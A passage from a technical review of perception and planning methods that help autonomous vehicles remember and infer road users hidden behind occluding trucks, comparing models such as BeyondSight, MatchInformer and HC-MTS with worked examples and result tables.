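| + frozen slot during occlusion | 77.6% | 19.6 |
| + separate appearance and position | 71.0% | 6.9 |
| + image features without location information | 82.0% | 30.1 |
| + walker (iSEE) | 86.3% | 80.9 |

Freezing the slot produced most of the gain in recognition, and the walker produced most of the gain in position. Separating appearance from position made both results worse at first, because the image features still contained information about location. The separation helped only after the researchers switched to features without that information. iSEE uses no labels, but its position score came close to the 85.0 that RAM, which needs them, achieved on the same occlusions.

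These results probably don't carry over well to driving. Following the content at the object's last location works when a cone covers a ball and carries it along, but a truck doesn't carry the car behind it. The walker has also learned some motion of its own, since it scored 80.5 on objects that were merely behind something else, against 57.8 for keeping the last visible position. But when the camera moved, as an ego vehicle's cameras do most of the time, these scores were 54.4 and 51.4, so the walker was barely better than assuming that the object had stayed still. RAM scored 83.2 with the moving camera. Paudel and colleagues trace much of iSEE's drop to the earlier stage that finds objects, which works less well when the camera moves.

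The test on real traffic was small, with only 39 occlusions of cars found in KITTI, lasting up to 2.2 seconds. iSEE returned the car to its slot in 48.4% of the scored cases, SlotContrast in 29.0% and RAM in 87.1%, which match 15, 9 and 27 out of 31. Because there were so few real examples, the walker had to learn from artificial occlusions, made by replacing the features of visible objects with features from elsewhere in the image. iSEE also gives positions in the image, so a planner would need a separate estimate of distance to use them.

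### BeyondSight through one time step

BeyondSight, which Papais and colleagues published in July 2026, again uses labels for hidden road users but works in the coordinates a planner uses. It extends SparseDrive, which represents each road user with an object query, a list of 256 numbers linked to a box with a position, size, heading and speed. SparseDrive starts each frame with 900 fresh queries at typical positions and carries over up to 600 from earlier frames, reducing their confidence as they age. The carried-over queries give SparseDrive a memory, but every query still depends on support from the current images.

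BeyondSight divides the update into three steps, each carried out by a decoder, a network component that takes in queries and returns revised ones:

prior = *D*₁(queries from the previous frame)

observed = *D*₂(current images, prior)

final = *D*₃(prior, observed)

The oncoming car is 50 metres from the crossing point and moving at 12 m/s when it disappears behind the truck. Frames are half a second apart. The prior decoder combines the car's previous query with its predicted motion, and should place the car about 44 metres from the crossing point in the next frame. The decoder then exchanges information between queries, so the estimate for one car can depend on the cars around it. It has no access to the images, so the truck's appearance can't overwrite the query.

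The observation decoder is SparseDrive's ordinary detector. It compares the prior queries and fresh ones with the current images, corrects the positions of visible road users, and gives each new arrival its first query. The truck blocks the hidden car in these images, so the decoder should return a low confidence for the car.

The fusion decoder then has two proposals for the car, one from each earlier step. It keeps and refines the one with the higher confidence. That should be the prior while the car is hidden, and the observed proposal once the car comes out from behind the truck.

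The model has a separate output that estimates whether each road user is observable, so it can represent a car that exists but is out of sight. An ordinary detector uses a single confidence score for both existence and visibility. The training labels for the observability output come from lidar and radar returns, so the network in effect learns to predict from camera images whether lidar or radar would detect the car.

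Papais and colleagues compare the sequence to Bayesian filtering, and it resembles the predict and update steps of a Kalman filter. The main difference is that BeyondSight selects one of the two estimates instead of averaging them as a Kalman filter does.

Selecting the more confident proposal can fail when a remembered car is no longer there. Suppose the car turned into a side street, and the ego vehicle now has a clear view of the empty place where the prior puts it. The observation decoder would again return a low confidence, as it did when the truck blocked the view, and the rule would again select the prior. The later refinement might lower the confidence, since it can draw on the observed queries, but the selection rule itself doesn't distinguish a blocked view from an empty place. Khurana and colleagues handled this case explicitly by removing predictions in places that the camera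 could see clearly.

### Which labels train which part

The total loss is a sum of losses for detection, mapping, motion prediction, planning and depth. Only some of these losses use the labels for hidden road users.

| Part | Uses images directly | Road users in its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prior decoder | no | visible and hidden |
| Observation decoder | yes | visible only |
| Fusion decoder | no | visible and hidden |
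| Observability output | no | visible and hidden, marked as such |
| Motion prediction | no | visible and hidden |

The observation decoder is trained only on visible road users, because training it on hidden ones would teach it to report cars in images that show only a truck. The prior and fusion decoders learn to keep the hidden road users. Papais and colleagues add a separate loss of the −ln(*p*) type for the observability output to the detection loss, with equal weight.

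The perception parts train first, for 100 passes through the data, and then all the parts train together for another ten. Road users more than 55 metres away are left out. This range covers most of what matters at an urban junction, but a car on a motorway at 30 m/s crosses it in less than two seconds.

Many of the labels BeyondSight trains on for hidden road users are forecasts, as in the most successful version of PermaTrack. This is less of a problem for training than for testing. The vehicle can't predict a sudden stop behind a truck from what it saw beforehand, so a label that assumes ordinary motion may train the network better than the true position would. However, forecast labels also leave BeyondSight with few examples from which to learn that hidden drivers sometimes stop.

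### How much it recovers

The table compares BeyondSight with SparseDrive trained on the standard labels.

| Measure | SparseDrive | BeyondSight |
|---|---|---|
| mAP, unobservable | 0 | 0.249 |
| mAP, observable | 0.415 | 0.421 |
| mAP, all | 0.389 | 0.413 |
| Detection score, unobservable | 0.255 | 0.306 |
| End-to-end prediction accuracy, unobservable | 0 | 0.285 |
| End-to-end prediction accuracy, observable | 0.492 | 0.496 |

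BeyondSight recovers many road users that SparseDrive loses, and it detects visible ones at least as well. Its mAP is about three fifths as high for hidden road users as for visible ones. The real gap is wider because the matching tolerance is larger for hidden road users.

The detection score rose much less than mAP, which makes up half of it. The other half measures the accuracy of the matched boxes and accounts for all of SparseDrive's 0.255. For BeyondSight, mAP contributes about 0.125, which leaves 0.182 for box accuracy. On average, BeyondSight's matched boxes were therefore less accurate than SparseDrive's in position, size, heading, speed or attributes, probably because SparseDrive matched only a few easy cases and BeyondSight also found harder ones.

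On the standard nuScenes benchmark, BeyondSight's mAP was 0.427, compared with 0.415 for SparseDrive. Papais and colleagues conclude that remembering hidden road users adds no false detections under the standard rules. But BeyondSight scored 0.421 on observable road users under the new rules. If both scores came from the same output, the standard score should be no higher than the new one, because only the standard rules penalise correctly remembered hidden cars. The standard test may have included only the hypotheses that the model had marked as observable, which could explain the higher score but would also have removed many false hypotheses. Papais and colleagues don't say whether they did this. If they did, the standard score provides no evidence about how many false hypotheses a planner would receive.

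Replacing the ResNet-50 image network with the larger ResNet-101 raised the standard mAP from 0.427 to 0.506, but the mAP on unobservable road users rose only from 0.249 to 0.274. SparseDrive scored zero on unobservable road users with either network. Better image processing evidently helps much more with road users the cameras can see, which suggests that the memory and its training mostly limit how well a model recovers the unseen ones.

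BeyondSight is only slightly larger and slower than SparseDrive. It has less than 5% more parameters (the numbers a network learns) and runs at 6.0 frames per second instead of 6.1 on one RTX 3090 graphics card, which adds about 3 milliseconds per frame. Both models are slow for driving, though, since a car at 12 m/s moves about 2 metres between updates.

### Is it the architecture or the labels?

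Papais and colleagues also trained partial versions of the model, adding one component at a time, with the standard labels and with the new ones.

| Version | Labels | mAP, observable | mAP, unobservable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | standard | 0.415 | 0 |
| + prior decoder | standard | 0.417 | 0 |
| + fusion decoder | standard | 0.413 | 0 |
| SparseDrive | new | 0.403 | 0.021 |
| + prior decoder | new | 0.406 | 0.126 |
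| + fusion decoder | new | 0.415 | 0.194 |
| + "unobservable supervision" | new | 0.418 | 0.213 |
| Full BeyondSight | new | 0.421 | 0.249 |

With the standard labels, every version scored zero on unobservable road users. The prior decoder can carry a query through an occlusion, but training penalised it for doing so. This is good evidence that better memory components alone won't enable models to detect hidden road users while the labels leave them out.

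The new labels alone also did little, raising SparseDrive's score only to 0.021 and reducing its mAP on observable road users from 0.415 to 0.403. SparseDrive relies on the images to detect every road user, so the new labels required it to find cars where the images show none. Adding the prior decoder, which works without images, raised the score to 0.126, the largest single gain. The fusion decoder added another 0.068 and returned the mAP on observable road users to its original level.

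The last two steps are harder to interpret. All five versions in the lower half used the new labels, so it is unclear what "unobservable supervision" adds. The term may refer to the loss for the observability output. The paper also doesn't explain how the full model differs from the version before it, although that step accounts for 0.036 of the final 0.249. Each version has a single score, with no measure of variation across training runs, so the smaller gains could partly be chance. But the increases from 0 to 0.021 to 0.126 to 0.249 are large enough to support the main conclusion that recovery needs both the labels and the memory.

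### Memory held in a grid or in scene features

BeyondSight's memory is a list of road users. A model can also store features of the scene by location, without first assigning them to objects. Two models from autumn 2026 do this to estimate occupancy, labelling each voxel (a small cube of space) as empty or as part of a car, a road surface and so on. *MemAnchorWorld* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts occupancy one to three seconds ahead from a car's cameras. *RoadOcc Learns When to Persist, Transport, or Refresh Memory* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates current occupancy from fixed roadside cameras. Not all memory in driving models concerns other road users. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the ego vehicle's earlier planning queries and ignores them if the driving command has changed.

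| | BeyondSight | MemAnchorWorld | RoadOcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | one query per road user | groups of 3D points with features and class probabilities | features for each cell of a fixed grid |
| How old content moves | a learned decoder updates each query | ego motion, then a learned velocity | a learned velocity for each location |
| How new evidence replaces it | the more confident proposal wins | older entries count for less | learned weights for old and new evidence |
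| Link to one object over time | yes | no | no |

The main advantage of storing scene features is that the detector doesn't have to recognise an object first. If a cyclist was too faint to detect before a van hid them, an object list has no entry for them, while a feature memory may still hold some trace. However, a planner needs the occupied voxels grouped into one car with one speed, and the stored features alone don't provide that.

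MemAnchorWorld adds a memory to SparseWorld, an existing forecasting model that uses images from the last two seconds. The memory holds up to 768 entries from about 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 seconds before the present. Each entry records when it was made, where the ego vehicle was and a score for how unambiguous its class was. The model converts the entry's points to coordinates relative to the ego vehicle's current position, then moves them by a learned velocity multiplied by the entry's age. The age includes the forecast interval, so an entry made 2.5 seconds ago is 3.5 seconds old in a one-second forecast.

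This is again constant-velocity extrapolation, with a network supplying the velocity. An error of 1 m/s in that velocity puts the remembered car 3.5 metres from where it should be. The model searches for entries only within 6 metres of each point it corrects, so an error above about 1.7 m/s could put the right entry outside that radius. A car that brakes while hidden would soon cause a larger error than that. Matching entries can change a point's class, position and probability of being occupied, but the memory adds no new points.

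The direct evidence on hidden vehicles consists of two illustrated scenes. The hidden part of the target vehicle covered six voxels in one scene and seven in the other. SparseWorld predicted none of them correctly, and MemAnchorWorld predicted four in each scene. The voxels are 0.4 metres wide, so each hidden part fills less than half a cubic metre. Jia and colleagues do not say how they chose the scenes, and two examples can't show how often MemAnchorWorld works.

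The overall results suggest that memory has a small effect. Occupancy is usually scored by mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true voxels divided by their combined volume, averaged over classes. MemAnchorWorld, which uses both memory retrieval and a component that corrects the forecast, raised mIoU from 13.20% to 13.55%, a gain of 0.35 percentage points. Memory retrieval alone added 0.04 points, and the correction component alone added 0.11.

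Another check by Jia and colleagues helps explain why. For one-second forecasts, the memory contained the right class for about 25% of the points that SparseWorld had misclassified, and the model corrected about 10% of those, or only some 2.4% of all SparseWorld's errors. The researchers note that their retrieval doesn't match objects over time, and they plan to improve this for moving scenes.

RoadOcc uses fixed cameras, so a stored road surface or building is always in the right place and only moving objects need adjustment. Bai and colleagues measured how often the stored class matched the class half a second later. For objects moving at 5 m/s or more, it matched in 39.6% of cases when they left the old content in place, and in 93.7% when they moved it by the object's true motion. For objects slower than 2 m/s, the figures were 85.2% and 86.5%. A car at 10 m/s moves 5 metres in half a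 second, more than its own length, so an unmoved memory would show it where it no longer is.

At each selected location, RoadOcc combines three sources of evidence. "Persist" uses the stored features from the same place, "Transport" uses those from the object's earlier position, estimated from its velocity, and "Refresh" uses only the current images. A network learns how much weight to give each. Its training labels depend on the object's true motion and the earlier occupancy. The label is Persist for a stationary object if the same class was there before, and Transport for a moving object if the same class was at the earlier position implied by its velocity. In all other cases, such as a car that has just come into view, the label is Refresh.

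For moving classes, RoadOcc reached an mIoU of 32.37%, compared with 27.66% for STCOcc, the model it builds on. In a controlled comparison, reading old content from the same place gave 30.10%, moving it by the estimated velocity gave 30.97%, and learning how to weight the sources gave 32.37%. Removing Refresh lowered the score from 32.37% to 32.05%. Three training runs of the complete model varied by only about 0.1 points, so even this 0.32-point drop is probably real.

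RoadOcc's gain over STCOcc was smaller with cameras on a moving vehicle. For moving classes, it was 0.79 points on nuScenes recordings, compared with 4.71 points at the roadside.

Bai and colleagues argue that history is most valuable for faint or hidden objects, but they report no separate score for hidden vehicles. RoadOcc may also be of limited help with a fully hidden car, because it applies its full memory only to a fixed number of locations, which it chooses partly by how strongly its current features suggest a moving object. If the car is behind a truck, the current images provide almost no such evidence.

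## What does the history add beyond the last seen position?

A hidden car's last observed position is a good estimate of its current position for only a fraction of a second. After that, the ego vehicle can also use the car's motion before it disappeared, the stretches of road that the sensors have observed to be empty, the layout of the lanes, and the behavior of other drivers who may be able to see the car.

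The table shows where the front of the oncoming car could be two seconds after it was last observed at 12 m/s. In this example, the truck hides the car's lane up to 20 metres beyond the last observed position. The limits are still 6 m/s² for braking and 2 m/s² for acceleration, with an added top speed of 16 m/s.

| What the ego vehicle uses | Possible distance past the last observed position | Length of road |
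|---|---|---|
| Last position and lane direction | 0–32 m | 32 m |
| + last speed | 12–28 m | 16 m |
| + nothing has come out from behind the truck | 12–20 m | 8 m |

Without a lane map, the area in the first row would be a circle with a radius of 32 metres. The car's last acceleration doesn't change these limits, because the driver can release the brake at any time, but it shifts the most likely position. A car that kept braking at 3 m/s² would have travelled 18 metres.

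The empty road beyond the truck also limits how fast the car can be going. To stay hidden for two seconds, a steadily braking car must slow by at least 2 m/s². If it still hasn't appeared after three seconds, it must have slowed to about 1.3 m/s or less. By then, a Kalman filter without new detections would put the car 36 metres along, 16 metres beyond the truck on visibly empty road. Khurana and colleagues delete such predictions. Doing so here would lose the car, although the same evidence supports moving the estimate back behind the truck. The right correction depends on the lane layout. If a side street opens behind the truck, the car may have turned off, and the empty road beyond can't show whether it did.

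### Road that the sensors have already cleared

Knowing that a stretch of road was empty remains useful for a short time after it goes out of view. Suppose a truck hides a lane from 0 to 20 metres, where traffic moves in the direction of increasing distance, and the sensors show that the lane is empty on both sides of the hidden stretch. The truck rolls forward, and one second later it hides the lane from 10 to 45 metres instead.

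| Stretch | At the start | One second later | Could a vehicle be there now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | hidden | visibly empty | no |
| 10–20 m | hidden | hidden | yes |
| 20–36 m | visibly empty | hidden | yes, if it came from the first 20 m |
| 36–45 m | visibly empty | hidden | no, it would have had to exceed 16 m/s |

A vehicle could be in 26 of the 35 hidden metres, but the last nine must still be empty. This inference holds only briefly, because a vehicle at the 36-metre mark needs little more than half a second to cover nine metres. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s would need six seconds.

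The general rule combines two conditions. Let *S* be the set of places where a hidden road user could be, *H* the occluded region, and *R*(*S*) everywhere a road user could get to from *S* in one time step. Then

*S*ₜ = *R*(*S*ₜ₋₁) ∩ *H*ₜ

At the first time step, *S* is the whole occluded region. If the ego vehicle has already detected a car, the calculation for that car can start from its measured position and speed instead. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) applies the rule to a grid and treats any cell not completely in view as possibly occupied, so rounding to whole cells never marks hidden road as empty.

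*Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas* (Wang, Burger and Stiller, 2021) added speed to the calculation. The method divides a hidden vehicle's possible positions and speeds into small rectangles, each covering 0.2 metres of road and 1 m/s of speed. At every time step, each rectangle grows to include every state the vehicle could reach by braking at up to 4 m/s² or accelerating at up to 3 m/s². For example, a rectangle covering 10.0 to 10.2 metres and 8 to 9 m/s would grow in one second to cover 16.0 to 20.7 metres and 4 to 12 m/s. The software then cuts the grown rectangles into small ones, merges those that fall in the same place, and deletes any that reach into visible road.

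Tracking the possible speeds of hidden vehicles helps when the obstacle blocking the view is moving. In one simulated scene, a vehicle doing 10 m/s passed the ego vehicle, which was doing 5 m/s. The method gradually ruled out slow vehicles hidden behind the passing one, because they would have dropped back into view. When the ego vehicle was faster, the method ruled out fast hidden vehicles instead.

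Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 hidden vehicles with random accelerations, and the rectangles covered all of those that stayed hidden. This tests the software more than the assumptions, because the simulated vehicles obeyed the same acceleration limits that were used to compute the rectangles. In two planning tests, the set of possible hidden vehicles was almost empty after about 3.5 seconds behind a fixed obstacle and 2.5 seconds behind a moving one. The ego vehicle then no longer had to slow down for hidden vehicles that earlier observations had ruled out.

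This works only if both ends of the hidden stretch stay in view. If a building hides one end, new vehicles can enter unseen at any speed up to the limit, and the set is no smaller than in a worst-case calculation without memory. The method also assumes that vehicles follow the centre of their lane and never reverse. *Foresee the Unseen* (Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) dropped the centre-line restriction to allow for hidden obstacles of any shape and orientation.

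A follow-up, *Share the Unseen* (Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, 2024), shows that memory can matter more than an extra sensor. The researchers simulated a left turn at a junction where a building and a passing vehicle blocked the view. Without memory, the ego vehicle came to a full stop, even when it had the view from a roadside sensor, because the passing vehicle hid the same lane from the ego vehicle and the sensor. With memory alone, the ego vehicle only slowed down for the building. With memory and the roadside sensor, it kept its target speed. The researchers then staged a similar situation with three trucks on a test track. The software correctly treated the lane behind a construction truck as empty, although neither the ego vehicle nor the roadside unit could see it and some messages between them were lost.

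These guarantees depend on the sensors never reporting occupied road as empty. If lidar misses a cyclist, the software treats the cyclist's position as empty and continues to do so for a while after a van blocks the view. Nyberg and colleagues rely on a separate filter to prevent such errors. They also assume that hidden traffic stays in its lane, doesn't reverse and keeps within 120% of the speed limit. Their 2026 contingency planner builds on the same sets and assumes perfect perception of everything in the line of sight.

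A set of this kind contains no probabilities, so a car that braked as hard as it could counts the same as one that drove on. For this reason, *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* calls reachability methods too conservative and adjusts them with learned data. In *From Shadows to Safety*, Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz (2025) instead fill the remaining area with imaginary road users who behave in different ways, so that the planner can weigh the risk from each. They have tested this only in simulation.

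### What other drivers reveal

Other drivers may react to road users that the automated vehicle cannot see. In *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) trained a network to turn one second of a visible driver's motion into a map of the 20 by 30 metre area ahead of that driver. The network returns several alternative maps with probabilities, because the same behaviour can have different causes. For example, someone driving at constant speed may be on an open road or in flowing traffic. A driver who stops is more informative. In one recorded scene, a car waiting to turn left blocked the automated vehicle's view of oncoming traffic. While it waited, the network marked the hidden road as occupied, and a car was passing there. When the driver began to turn, the network marked the road as free.

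Not every stopped vehicle is evidence of a hidden road user. The truck in the left-turn example is waiting for a gap in the traffic on the ego vehicle's side of the road, so it would stand still whether or not a car was coming up beside it. A driver who has a clear view of the oncoming lane and is waiting to pull out of a side street would provide much better evidence.

When several drivers are visible, the method combines their maps. If two drivers' maps each give an 80% chance that a cell is occupied, the combined figure is about 92%. This calculation assumes that the drivers react independently, but often they don't. For example, two drivers stopped in the same queue may both be reacting to the car in front.

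On drone recordings from one junction, the method correctly classified 66% of the occupied hidden cells and 72% of the free ones. A simpler method, which sorts driver behaviour into groups and looks up how often each cell was occupied, scored 83% and 68%. The newer method missed more of the hidden vehicles but raised fewer false alarms. The researchers trained and tested both methods at the same junction, so part of the accuracy may come from learned patterns of where traffic usually is there.

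Itkina and colleagues designed their method for road users the vehicle has never seen. The same evidence has a different effect if the vehicle detected a car two seconds ago. For example, a driver with a clear view might wait 90% of the time if a car is coming and 20% of the time if none is.

| | Never seen, 10% chance beforehand | Seen earlier, 90% chance beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The driver waits | 33% | 98% |
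| The driver pulls out | 1% | 53% |

The waiting driver is a reason for caution, but far from proof that a hidden car is there if the sensors have no record of one. If they have tracked the car, the chance that it is there is still about even after the driver pulls out, so the ego vehicle should still not turn. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses a low starting probability for hidden vehicles to avoid overcautious driving when there is no other evidence. That makes sense for a vehicle that has never been seen, but using it for one the sensors have tracked would discard most of the information that the history adds.

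Wrong inferences can also make a plan worse. Christianos, Karkus and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models*, added predicted paths to the maps and gave them to a planner. They compared the resulting plans with those of a planner that had the labelled positions of all road users in the nuScenes recordings. In critical scenes, ignoring hidden road users raised the cost of the plan by 8.0%, while predicting them raised it by 6.0%. Over all scenes, ignoring them raised the cost by 0.3% and predicting them by 8.9%, presumably because the planner was avoiding vehicles that weren't there. When the planner drove in a replay of the recordings, the differences were all below 1%.

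### SceneInformer and MatchInformer

A single network can combine past motion, lane layout and the behaviour of other drivers. *Scene Informer* (Lange, Li and Kochenderfer, 2023) presents one that takes one second of tracks and a lane map as input. It places points in a blind area, estimates the probability that each is occupied, and predicts seven possible paths from each over the next four seconds. In one scene, the researchers changed which of two visible cars was moving. The estimated probability of occupancy at a point in the middle of the junction rose from low to high, and the predicted direction of travel there also changed.

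SceneInformer's precision is only 0.0184 because it flags far too many points as occupied. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trace the problem to its training, which penalises missing an occupied point 50 times as heavily as flagging an empty one. With that weighting, a network minimises its loss by giving a point an occupancy probability above 50% whenever the true probability exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. The training also gives no credit for near misses, so flagging all the points around a likely position is the safer choice.

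MatchInformer (Rothenhäusler and colleagues, January 2026) keeps most of this design but changes the training. For every tenth of a second of history, the software uses ray casting to find which areas were in view. It then places points 1.5 metres apart in the currently hidden area, and one more at the latest position of each observed road user. The network compares every point with the tracks and the lanes. For each point, it returns a class (car, bicycle, pedestrian or nothing), a small shift in position, a heading, and several possible paths with probabilities.

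During training, a procedure called Hungarian matching assigns each real road user to exactly one point. It chooses the assignment with the lowest total cost, where the cost of pairing a point with a road user is

cost = λ₁ × distance − λ₂ × probability of the correct class

Suppose point A is 0.2 metres from a hidden car and the network gives it a 10% probability of being a car, while point B is 1.5 metres away with 80%. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.7, so the procedure matches the car to A, which has the lower score. If λ₂ is 3, A scores −0.1 and B scores −0.9, so it matches the car to B. Training then treats B as correct apart from a small position error. All the other points get the label "nothing", so flagging the same car twice now increases the loss.

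The second change separates heading from motion. The network predicts each path from the road user's own viewpoint, for example straight ahead or turning left, and the software rotates it by the predicted heading θ:

Δ*x* = cos θ Δ*x*′ − sin θ Δ*y*′

Δ*y* = sin θ Δ*x*′ + cos θ Δ*y*′

The primes mark movement as seen from the road user, so the network can learn what a left turn looks like once instead of separately for every direction of travel. Describing movement this way reduced the average displacement error for hidden road users from 0.84 to 0.78 metres with little occlusion and from 0.97 to 0.88 metres with the most occlusion.

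The test used the Waymo motion data, with one second of history and a four-second forecast. The occlusion level is the probability that each nearby road user blocks the view. Even at 0%, one blind area remains for the model to fill in. The displacement errors in the table are for the best of several predicted paths. The SceneInformer figures come from a version that Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained themselves.

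| Measure | SceneInformer | MatchInformer |
|---|---|---|
| MCC within 2 m, lowest occlusion | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| MCC within 2 m, highest occlusion | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Average error, hidden, lowest / highest | 0.85 / 0.98 m | 0.78 / 0.88 m |
| Average error, observed, lowest / highest | 0.26 / 0.43 m | 0.24 / 0.40 m |
| Error after 4 s, hidden, lowest / highest | 1.42 / 1.60 m | 1.17 / 1.31 m |
| Error after 4 s, observed, lowest / highest | 0.62 / 0.98 m | 0.54 / 0.86 m |

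MatchInformer is clearly better at finding hidden road users, but it still misses many. When nearly all the points are empty, the MCC (the correlation between flagged and occupied points) is close to the square root of precision times recall. A score of 0.40 would fit a model that finds 40% of the hidden road users and is correct for 40% of the points it flags. Training the network only to find road users, without predicting their paths, raised the scores to 0.45 and 0.31, so the two tasks interfere with each other to some extent.

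Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that the scores barely improve beyond a tolerance of 2 metres, and conclude that MatchInformer usually places a road user within 2 metres once it has detected one. Part of this pattern comes from the grid, whose neighbouring points are 1.5 metres apart. A prediction at the point next to the correct one therefore counts at a tolerance of 2 metres but not at 1 metre. At the lowest occlusion level, the score rises only from 0.27 to 0.28 when the tolerance goes from zero to 1 metre, then jumps to 0.40 at 2 metres.

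The displacement errors look very small for road users that the ego vehicle can't see, but they probably reflect how well the model forecasts motion more than how well it finds hidden road users. In the original SceneInformer tests, Lange and colleagues gave a comparison model the true position of each hidden road user as its starting point. Rothenhäusler and colleagues don't explain how the average error accounts for road users that the model missed.

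The illustrations comparing SceneInformer and MatchInformer include two scenes, each with one hidden car that the ego vehicle had seen earlier and another it had never seen. Both models located the car seen earlier, SceneInformer as a large patch and MatchInformer as two or three points. Both missed the never-seen car completely in one scene and gave it some probability in the other. We would expect this if past motion is the strongest evidence, but two chosen scenes can't establish that. The published scores combine hidden road users that were seen earlier with those that were never seen.

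In the same scenes, the right-hand side of the blind area had been in view shortly before. MatchInformer gave it a low probability of being occupied, while SceneInformer often flagged it, although both had the same history. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take this as a sign that MatchInformer uses earlier visibility. They may be right, but MatchInformer also flags fewer points everywhere, which would produce the same result. The paper lists tracks and lanes as inputs to the network and doesn't mention a map of past empty space, so the network would have to infer what had been in view from the movements of the ego vehicle and the obstacle. A test that changed only whether the blind area had been in view earlier would show whether MatchInformer uses that information.

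MatchInformer makes less use of the lanes than it could. In a scene where a parked car partly blocked the view of a road, it gave points on the far side the same heading as points on the near side, although traffic there moves in the opposite direction. This error is most noticeable when no vehicle is visible in the opposite lane. Because the software rotates each path by the heading, the error reverses the forecast. An oncoming car at 10 m/s would be predicted to drive away, and the forecast would be off by 20 metres after one second. If the automated vehicle had seen the car earlier, the car's measured heading should prevent this, provided the observation is still in the model's input.

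### When the stored second runs out

Both networks use only the last second of data for each prediction and carry nothing over from earlier predictions. A car that disappeared 0.6 seconds ago still has 0.4 seconds of track in the input. After 1.1 seconds it has none, and the model cannot distinguish it from a car that the sensors never detected. Observations of empty road also drop out of the input after one second, even if a pedestrian would have needed six seconds to cross that stretch.

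This also limits what the tests show about recovery, because any hidden road user that the models had "seen earlier" had been out of view for less than a second. In the earlier braking example, constant-speed extrapolation was only 1.5 metres off after one second, so a simple tracker would probably have done well on the test cases too. Neither paper compares the models with one.

Engineers can get around the limit by lengthening the window, since the Waymo scenes last 20 seconds, but this requires a larger input and more complicated training. They can also have a tracker keep estimating the hidden car's position and add those estimates to the window. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicles can often track road users through temporary occlusions, so their strictest test gives the model less information than a vehicle would have. A model that updates its own memory, as Papais and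 colleagues' model does with stored queries, has no fixed cut-off, though it can still lose the information gradually.

### Testing hidden candidates against the past

*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, September 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much a longer record of empty road helps. Its method, HC-MTS, works backwards in time, whereas Wang, Burger and Stiller worked forwards.

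HC-MTS first fills the current blind area with candidates: vehicles in the lanes, pointing in the direction of traffic, and pedestrians on crosswalks, walkable areas and road edges. It gives each candidate a range of possible speeds and past manoeuvres, such as braking or turning, and calculates where it would have been in each earlier frame. On a straight road, one step back is

*v*₋₁ = *v* − *a*Δ*t*

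*x*₋₁ = *x* − ½(*v* + *v*₋₁)Δ*t*

The method rejects a history as soon as it passes through road that was visibly empty, overlaps a detected road user, leaves the mapped area or breaks the limits on speed and turning. It keeps a candidate if at least one of that candidate's histories passes all these checks.

In the one-lane example, a candidate vehicle at 40 metres with a steady speed of 12 m/s would have been at 28 metres one second ago, where the road was visibly empty, so this history is ruled out. A candidate at 30 metres moving at 12 m/s would have been at 18 metres, behind the truck, which is possible. At 5 m/s, it would have been at 25 metres, in plain view, which rules it out. A vehicle could therefore be at 30 metres only if it is moving fast.

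Tan and colleagues counted the surviving candidates in eight Waymo scenes picked at random from those with a relevant blind area. Twenty frames last two seconds at the dataset's usual rate.

| Past frames used | Vehicles removed | Pedestrians removed | All removed | Candidates left per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | 3,735 |
| 5 | 7.0% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 3,466 |
| 10 | 11.8% | 15.6% | 12.1% | 3,282 |
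| 20 | 18.1% | 21.7% | 18.5% | 3,046 |

The percentages compare each row with a memory of one frame, so they leave out candidates that the first frame had already removed. Pedestrian candidates are ruled out faster than cars because pedestrians move slowly. A pedestrian could have reached a place that was empty a second ago from only a few hidden places, while a car could have driven in from further down a blind stretch of road. The reduction for all candidates ranged from 4.6% to 35.4% across scenes. It was largest where the ego vehicle's own movement had opened up the view and smallest where the same area had stayed hidden throughout.

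This effect is much weaker than in the simulations by Wang and colleagues, where almost all the possible hidden vehicles were ruled out within a few seconds. Those simulations concentrated on narrow blind areas with both ends in view, the most favourable case. The eight Waymo scenes are a small sample, but they probably represent ordinary traffic better.

HC-MTS then uses the surviving vehicles to search for the hidden manoeuvre that would cause the ego vehicle the most trouble. In six of the eight scenes, it found a manoeuvre that would cause a collision if the ego vehicle kept to its planned path, but the ego vehicle could avoid each collision by changing its plan. The search found no such manoeuvre in the other two scenes.

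Removing 18% of the candidates can reduce or increase the error of a position estimate, depending on which candidates are removed. Suppose a hidden car is equally likely to be anywhere on a 35-metre stretch. A guess in the middle is off by 8.8 metres on average. If the history rules out 18% of the stretch at one end, a guess in the middle of what remains is off by 7.2 metres on average. If it rules out the same length in the middle, the average error of a central guess rises to about 10.3 metres, because the remaining positions are further from the centre.

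The count also does not show that the method removed the right candidates. Tan and colleagues designed HC-MTS so that each extra frame can only remove candidates, so the count would fall even if the real road user were among those removed. They did not compare the remaining candidates with the true positions of hidden road users. HC-MTS also tries only a limited number of past manoeuvres, so it may reject a real car whose driver did something else. Wang and colleagues avoid this particular risk by making their sets slightly too large. The drone recordings described earlier could be used to test directly how often the true position remains among the candidates and how much of the road remains a possible location.

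HC-MTS can also wrongly reject the true position of a road user seen earlier. Suppose the sensors detected a car 1.5 seconds ago and a truck hides it now. A 20-frame check rejects the car's real history because it passes through a place where the sensors detected a road user, in this case the car itself. The candidate at the car's true position remains only if a different, invented history fits. HC-MTS is meant for road users that may never have been observed, and an ego vehicle using it would need to separately track every car it has already seen.

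## What goes wrong when the occlusion lasts?

BeyondSight finds fewer hidden road users the longer they stay hidden, and more of its hypotheses match no actual road user. Papais and colleagues group its results by the time since each road user was last observable. The last column of the table converts their two rates into counts.

| Time hidden | mAP | Detection score | Recall | False discovery rate | Hypotheses per 100 hidden road users |
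|---|---|---|---|---|---|
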